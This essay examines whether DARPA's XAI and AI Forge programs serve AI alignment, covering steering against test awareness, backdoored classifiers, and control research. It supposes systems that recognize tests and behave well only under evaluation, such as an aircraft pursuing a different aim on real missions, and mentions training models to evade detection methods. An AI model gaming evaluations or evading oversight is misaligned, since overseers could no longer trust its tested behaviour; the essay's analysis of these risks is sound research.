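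*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers can reduce this awareness through steering, in which they find a direction v associated with it and change a layer's activations from x to x − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. They can then see how the model behaves when it is less aware of the test. This simple method worked better than more complex ones.

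Hendrycks and Hiscott would have little reason to object to steering, since representation engineering does much the same thing. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much effort should go into explaining mechanisms in detail, and Casper's benchmarks could help settle it. However, Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems requires more than a useful tool, because researchers would also need to know what their methods miss.

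Nanda discussed this limit in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, suggesting that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be valuable if researchers combined it with other techniques. Suppose a tool can detect nine out of ten dangerous concepts, and each check finds a detectable one with probability 0.9. One check misses a dangerous concept 19% of the time. Three independent checks reduce this only to about 10%, and further checks barely help because the tool cannot detect the remaining concepts.

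## Does security-funded interpretability serve alignment?

The XAI program and an alignment grant both supported Meng and colleagues' research on editing facts in language models. The work suited both funders, but a military agency and an alignment funder do not always want the same research. This difference matters more now that DARPA has a second program covering interpretability, AI Forge.

### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

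In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control means techniques for making AI systems reliably carry out human intent. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. The plan named the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as DARPA's partners.

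DARPA announced the program on June 1, 2026 (*AI Forge*, 2026), along with 15 research challenges, five on each subject. The challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* guide for university teams describes them in detail.

DARPA argued that private industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly true of interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams working on it. But AI Forge also aims to give university researchers access to the largest models and the computing power to study them.

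DARPA's goal for interpretability research in AI Forge is "operational interpretability" rather than explanations in routine settings. The methods should suit a particular user's role, work on large systems and produce verifiable claims. They should help personnel anticipate failures and understand a model's uncertainty, and researchers should test them on benchmarks drawn from real missions. The XAI program's goals also included explaining when a system fails and when to trust it. AI Forge adds a requirement for verification and focuses much more on what happens inside the model.

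The five interpretability challenges were:

1. Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress.
2. Trace a failure that emerges over many interactions back to its cause, without access to the model's internals.
3. Automate explanations for different users and kinds of data, and keep checking that the explanations are correct.
4. Explain why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions, including how it set goals, planned, used tools and updated its memory.
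5. Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when they surpass human experts.

DARPA wrote that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, while national security needs testable claims about causes. Bau and colleagues had made such claims about scene classifiers by switching units off.

Researchers can also test what caused a failure without examining the model's internals. Suppose an agent follows a convoy through a day of drone video and reports the wrong depot at step 60, perhaps because it misread a clock at step 4. An investigator could correct the time in a saved copy of step 4 and rerun the agent from there 100 times. If it names the wrong depot in 10 runs, compared with 70 without the correction, and changes to other steps make little difference, the misread clock is very likely the main cause. This test requires a record of every step, so DARPA's challenge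 on long failures includes keeping verifiable records.

The challenge on automated explanations includes a warning that automation risks "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and dangerous over-trust. DARPA wanted continuous verification to keep explanations that look helpful from becoming a means of deception. This is a change from 2016, when DARPA left faithfulness out of its measures.

### The second set of challenges

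DARPA planned to update the challenges every six months. GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, has published an outline of the second edition, *Critical AI Challenges, Cycle 2*. It has nine challenges, down from 15, and only two concern interpretability, one on predicting emerging failures and the other on establishing their causes. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

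The new edition has a fourth subject, AI assurance, or justifying continued trust in a system for a particular mission. This subject includes the old interpretability challenge on scientific research, which was always more about checking results than understanding models. The other challenge under AI assurance is to keep the case for trusting a system up to date as conditions change.

The cut from five to two may therefore be smaller than it looks, because research on internal mechanisms, long failures and agents' actions could all help establish what caused a failure. But none of the nine titles mentions explanations for users, which were the XAI program's main subject. The emphasis has moved toward finding faults and assigning responsibility for them.

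### Money and projects

AI Forge pays for university-led projects lasting up to a year. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses. The first round of applications capped projects at $1.5 million each, excluding computing costs.

That round had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At about the same time, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA appears not to have announced any awards since then, so the program can be judged only on its plans and rules, not on findings.

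MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* reported in October 2026 that AI Forge was a $40 million initiative. At the first round's per-project cap, that would fund about 26 projects if none of it went to computing or administration.

| | XAI program | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017 to 2021 | Announced in June 2026 |
| Government partners | DARPA, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator | DARPA and NSF, with CAISI |
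| Systems | Mostly classifiers and game-playing agents | Large models and AI agents |
| Research teams | Universities and companies, for up to four years | Led by universities, for up to one year |
| Planned funding | $800,000 to $2 million per team per year | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project |
| Evidence of success | Users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust | Testable causal claims and benchmarks based on missions |
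| Faithfulness | Not among the measures | An explicit concern in the first set of challenges |

DARPA also has a program, CLARA, that combines machine learning with automated reasoning because machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

### The argument from military need

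Someone who cares about alignment could welcome this funding on four grounds:

1. A military that cannot predict what an AI system will do has reason to pay for research into understanding it.
2. What an operator needs to know about the system is also what an overseer needs to know.
3. Researchers publish the results, and the results carry over to other systems.
4. The funder's aims do not distort the research.

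Here, an overseer is someone responsible for ensuring that a system pursues the aims people intend, even when nobody is watching it. If all four premises hold, security agencies are funding alignment research, even if that isn't their goal.

### Testing, understanding and speed

A military can often predict how a system will behave without understanding how it works. If a missile's guidance system passes 200 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1.5%, because a system that failed 1.5% of the time would pass all 200 only about 5% of the time.

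But that figure applies only to conditions like those in the tests. DARPA originally argued for the XAI program on the grounds that conditions in the field would often differ. An operator who knows that a classifier relies on loading docks can expect trouble on open roads before anyone has tested it there. A military therefore has most reason to fund work on understanding its systems when it cannot test them in the conditions it will face.

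Inspection also takes time. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of containing a fault that ordinary tests would miss and that would cost $400 million, and inspecting the model's internals would find it 40% of the time. The inspection then saves an average of $8 million (0.05 × 0.4 × $400 million). If it costs $2 million and takes two months, it is worth doing only if each month of delay costs less than $3 million. Officials who think delay costs more than that will skip the inspection, even though the fault is just as likely.

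US policy in 2026 strongly favors speed in military AI. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on January 9 under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the strategy as part of an agenda for AI at "wartime speed".

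The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The strategy treats adoption rates as a decisive variable to measure and manage. A department with these priorities may still fund interpretability research, but it has less reason to wait for the results before fielding a system.

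### Whether a weapon still has to be explainable

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, so they can make informed decisions about engaging targets.

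What counts as appropriate under the clause depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference with the system. The clause sets no test for explanations, so a designer might satisfy it with saliency maps that look clear but are unfaithful. It also covers only weapon systems, so it would not by itself apply to the software that flags video for DARPA's analyst.

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive was last updated in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in the summer.

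Under the 2023 text, explainability is still a loose design requirement for autonomous weapons, but not a general condition for fielding military AI. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board's power might extend to it. A revised directive could also keep the wording but change how strictly officials apply it, so the clause is only modest evidence that the military will insist on understanding its systems.

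### An operator's questions and an overseer's

DARPA's test operator is already something of an overseer, but the two roles lead to different questions.

| An operator asks | An overseer asks |
|---|---|
| Is this output right? | What would the system do if nobody checked its outputs? |
| In which conditions does it fail? | Does it behave differently when it recognizes a test? |
| Can I give it this mission? | Should anyone be able to give it this mission? |
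| How do I correct this error? | Did the correction change its aims, or only its behavior where people can see it? |

How much this difference matters depends on the system. Suppose a classifier looks for military trucks in aerial pictures. It makes mistakes, but it treats a picture the same way in a test as on a mission. It correctly classifies 784 of 800 test pictures taken over dry ground and 140 of 200 taken over snow, or 92.4% overall. A faithful explanation shows that it relies partly on the dust behind moving trucks, which is missing over snow.

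An operator who knows this can check the snow pictures herself. If she gets 190 of the 200 right, she and the classifier together get 974 right, or 97.4%. An overseer who knows it can keep the classifier off winter missions until the developers retrain it. For a system like this, an explanation that really helps either the operator or the overseer will usually help both.

An operator and an overseer may weigh a classifier's errors differently. If the classifier mistakes a school bus for a military truck, the error endangers the people on the bus, who are not the classifier's users. A measure of the operator's accuracy counts this error the same as a missed truck unless the researchers give it more weight. An overseer would want to know who is at risk from each kind of mistake.

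A system that behaves well only when tested is a much harder case. Suppose an autonomous aircraft recognizes simulations and flies perfectly in them, but pursues a different aim on real missions. The operator in DARPA's setup would watch simulated flights, then read the aircraft's explanations in an after-action review. Those explanations could even be faithful, because in the simulator the aircraft does turn back to save its battery, a reason it gives.

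The explanations would succeed by the XAI program's measures, because the operator would find them satisfying, predict the simulated flights correctly and rely on the aircraft exactly when it was right. The explanations would also make her more confident about sending the aircraft on a real mission.

More tests help only if the system sometimes fails to recognize them. Suppose 1% of systems have this fault, sound systems pass every test, and a faulty system passes a test only if it recognizes it, which happens with probability r. After 20 passes, the probability that a system is faulty is

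0.01r²⁰ / (0.01r²⁰ + 0.99)

If r is 0.9, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If r is 0.99, it falls only to 0.82%. If the system recognizes every test, the probability stays at 1% however many tests it passes.

A check of the model's internals could provide evidence that these tests cannot. If 1% of systems are faulty, and a method flags 80% of those and 5% of sound ones, a flagged system has about a 14% chance of being faulty. That is a good reason to investigate further, though most flags would still be false alarms. To estimate such rates, researchers need systems with known faults, which they usually have to plant themselves, as Anthropic did for its auditing contest.

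A military has its own reasons to fear a system that behaves well only when tested, since an aircraft that is reliable only in exercises could lose a battle. DARPA acknowledged in the AI Forge guide that capable agents can game an evaluation if they learn that they are in one. It called for tests for deception and goal drift, and for secure environments designed on the assumption that an agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's.

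These are an overseer's concerns, so the second premise is stronger for AI Forge than for the XAI program. But DARPA put them under AI control, not interpretability. Much of the control research would develop ways to restrict an agent's permissions or correct its behavior while it runs, which does not require knowing why it went wrong. Such controls may protect people from a misaligned system without making it better aligned.

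### Poisoned classifiers as common ground

The XAI program's best example of overlap between security and alignment is Carnegie Mellon's tool for spotting poisoned classifiers. A poisoned classifier is a simple example of a system that behaves well only when tested. If an attacker adds a small yellow square to some training pictures of trucks and labels them "car", the classifier learns to label pictures "car" whenever the square appears. If none of 10,000 test pictures contains the square, the classifier can score 95% with or without this backdoor.

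An inspector cannot try every possible pattern, so the tool generates images that suggest which ones to test. Suppose a yellow square changes the answer from "truck" to "car" in 96 of 100 pictures, while a gray square in the same place does so in only 3. Both squares cover the same part of the truck, so the yellow pattern must be responsible for the difference. Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps in the same way, as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment.

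Security agencies want such tools because an enemy could tamper with their systems. Alignment researchers would want them because training might produce hidden behavior that nobody planted. In both cases, an inspector has to discover the conditions under which a system's behavior changes.

AI Forge's robustness challenges continue this work. DARPA noted that even a very small, fixed number of manipulated files can create a backdoor, and that clean data probably can't be guaranteed for models trained on text from across the internet. It therefore asked for ways to limit the influence of suspect data, and for tests that detect a backdoor's effects even if nobody can find the files that caused it.

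The comparison with misaligned systems is limited because a yellow square is a single visible pattern, which a person can copy and try elsewhere. A language model might recognize a test from many weak clues, such as unusually tidy files, a fictional company and a task with an obvious score. Removing any one clue might not change the model's behavior, so an inspector who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none mattered. A tool for finding visible triggers is a useful start, but research on backdoors would have to go well beyond it to serve alignment in the hardest cases.

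### Who can use the results

The XAI program's research on image generators led to a method for editing language models, which supports the hope that military-funded results spread. Few people could have planned this in 2017, but it depended on other researchers being free to read and build on the work.

The rules for AI Forge also favor openness. DARPA describes the projects as fundamental research, whose results researchers can ordinarily publish. GovSignals advises teams to release their work under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets others use and change the software. These terms are about as favorable to outside alignment researchers as one could expect from a defense program.

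DARPA's request for information on AI Forge gives some reason for caution about how widely the research would be shared. DARPA asked universities whether they could support classified research and which government terms, such as restrictions on publication, tended to delay their contracts. Universities routinely answer such questions, and DARPA did not say that AI Forge would be classified. But it described sharing intellectual property among the program's participants, with open licensing as a preference. That would help an outside alignment researcher much less than a public release.

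The program also limits who can do the research. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. An alignment researcher abroad might be able to read the results but could not lead a project.

Access to models may matter more than access to papers. An open license on a team's code does not give others the weights of the model the team studied. If a team reports a mechanism for deception in a company's model, outsiders can repeat the analysis on another model but may be unable to check the original claim.

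The kind of access teams get also affects which research they can do. Teams in the first round get models and computing through the cloud, and they estimate in their proposals how much computing or how many model credits they need. With credits for sending prompts to a model, researchers could rerun an agent with one step changed, but they couldn't switch off units or train a sparse autoencoder, because both require access to the model's activations.

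Even public results may apply only to the model studied, and DeepMind's findings about Chinchilla held up less well when only the task's format changed. A description of one military model's internals would therefore be of little use to someone overseeing another. A reliable method for producing such descriptions would be much more valuable, but it may be hard to develop in a one-year project, given that five years passed between Network Dissection and Meng and colleagues' model edits.

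Publication can also help attackers. A tool for inspecting classifiers could show an attacker how to exploit a poisoned one, and someone who knows how a detection method works could train a model to evade it. Security agencies therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some results, including results that alignment researchers would most like to see.

### Adoption as a measure of success

Even if DARPA publishes everything, it still decides which questions researchers try to answer. DARPA hypothesizes that AI Forge's research can accelerate the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Adoption is a natural aim for an agency that develops technology, but it is a poor measure of whether an explanation is correct.

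Suppose an agency is considering ten systems, three of which have serious hidden faults. One interpretability method finds all three faults, so the agency fields seven systems. Another produces clear, reassuring explanations but finds none of the faults, so the agency fields all ten. The second method scores higher if success is measured by the number of systems adopted. The experiments on overreliance suggest this is a realistic danger.

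DARPA could reply that it wants justified confidence, and that a military suffers badly when its systems fail. The AI Forge guide supports this reply by calling for verification and warning about unfaithful explanations. But a rare fault might not appear for years, while the number of systems in use is known every month. To reward truth, the program would have to give credit for methods that stop a bad system from being fielded. It could, for instance, test them on systems with planted faults and count the faults they find.

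Some of the challenges assume answers to questions that an overseer might want to leave open. One concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. This makes oversight harder, since the system may have changed since people tested it. DARPA took the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asked researchers to make the process secure. It did not ask them to consider whether a particular weapon should learn in the field at all.

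DARPA likewise wanted containment and intervention that do not degrade mission performance. A safety measure that makes a system useless will probably go unused, but sometimes the right intervention is to stop the mission. The program does not rule this out, since DARPA allowed for pausing an agent and wanted models to request guidance when the stakes are high. Still, limiting harm to the mission is part of what the program requires of a safety method.

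Representatives of the AI companies helped choose the challenges, and DARPA offers the companies a way to gain "national security credibility" and help shape the tools for verifying AI. Excluding them would be unwise because they know their models best. But a company that sells a model has an incentive to prefer tests that its model will pass, so an outside evaluator with the power to publish failures would be a useful check.

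*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a wider risk, that military safety-engineering standards can set precedents for evaluating civilian systems, and the other way around. The military standard it discusses calls for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the remaining risks to an acceptable level. What is acceptable may depend on the alternative. A commander under attack might reasonably use a system with a 5% failure rate, but a hospital with time to call a specialist should not.

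A demanding military test for hidden faults could also benefit civilians by leading hospitals and banks to expect the same of their suppliers. A published benchmark should report which faults a method finds and misses separately from the level of risk a particular user accepts, so that civilian users can apply their own thresholds to the same evidence.

### Whose intent a controllable system serves

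AI Forge's guide often refers to "operator intent". A controllable system follows that intent, returns to it after straying, and gives evidence that it will keep doing so. Such control solves an important part of the alignment problem, since a system that ignores its operator may harm people regardless of what the operator wants. But alignment concerns what people intend, and many people affected by a military system will never operate it.

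The conflict is clearest when an operator gives an unlawful order, such as telling an agent to search private messages for the names of peaceful protesters. A perfectly controllable agent would comply, and a faithful explanation would show that it was doing what the operator asked. A human analyst given the same order might refuse, report it or at least work slowly. Automating the task removes that check unless the designers build another one.

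Who should command an army is a question for law and politics that interpretability methods cannot settle. It would be unreasonable to reject control research because a bad commander might benefit from it. An agent that obeys nobody is no safeguard against abuse, since there is no reason to expect it to disobey only unlawful orders.

But technical choices affect how well the law can work. DARPA wants verifiable records of what systems did, so that operators can analyze errors and assign accountability. Records that only the operator's own unit can read will mainly help that unit run its missions. If an inspector general, a court or a legislative committee can read them too, they could reveal an unlawful order as well as a faulty agent. The same software could support either arrangement, and AI Forge's published challenges do not specify who outside the chain of command would have access to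 the records.
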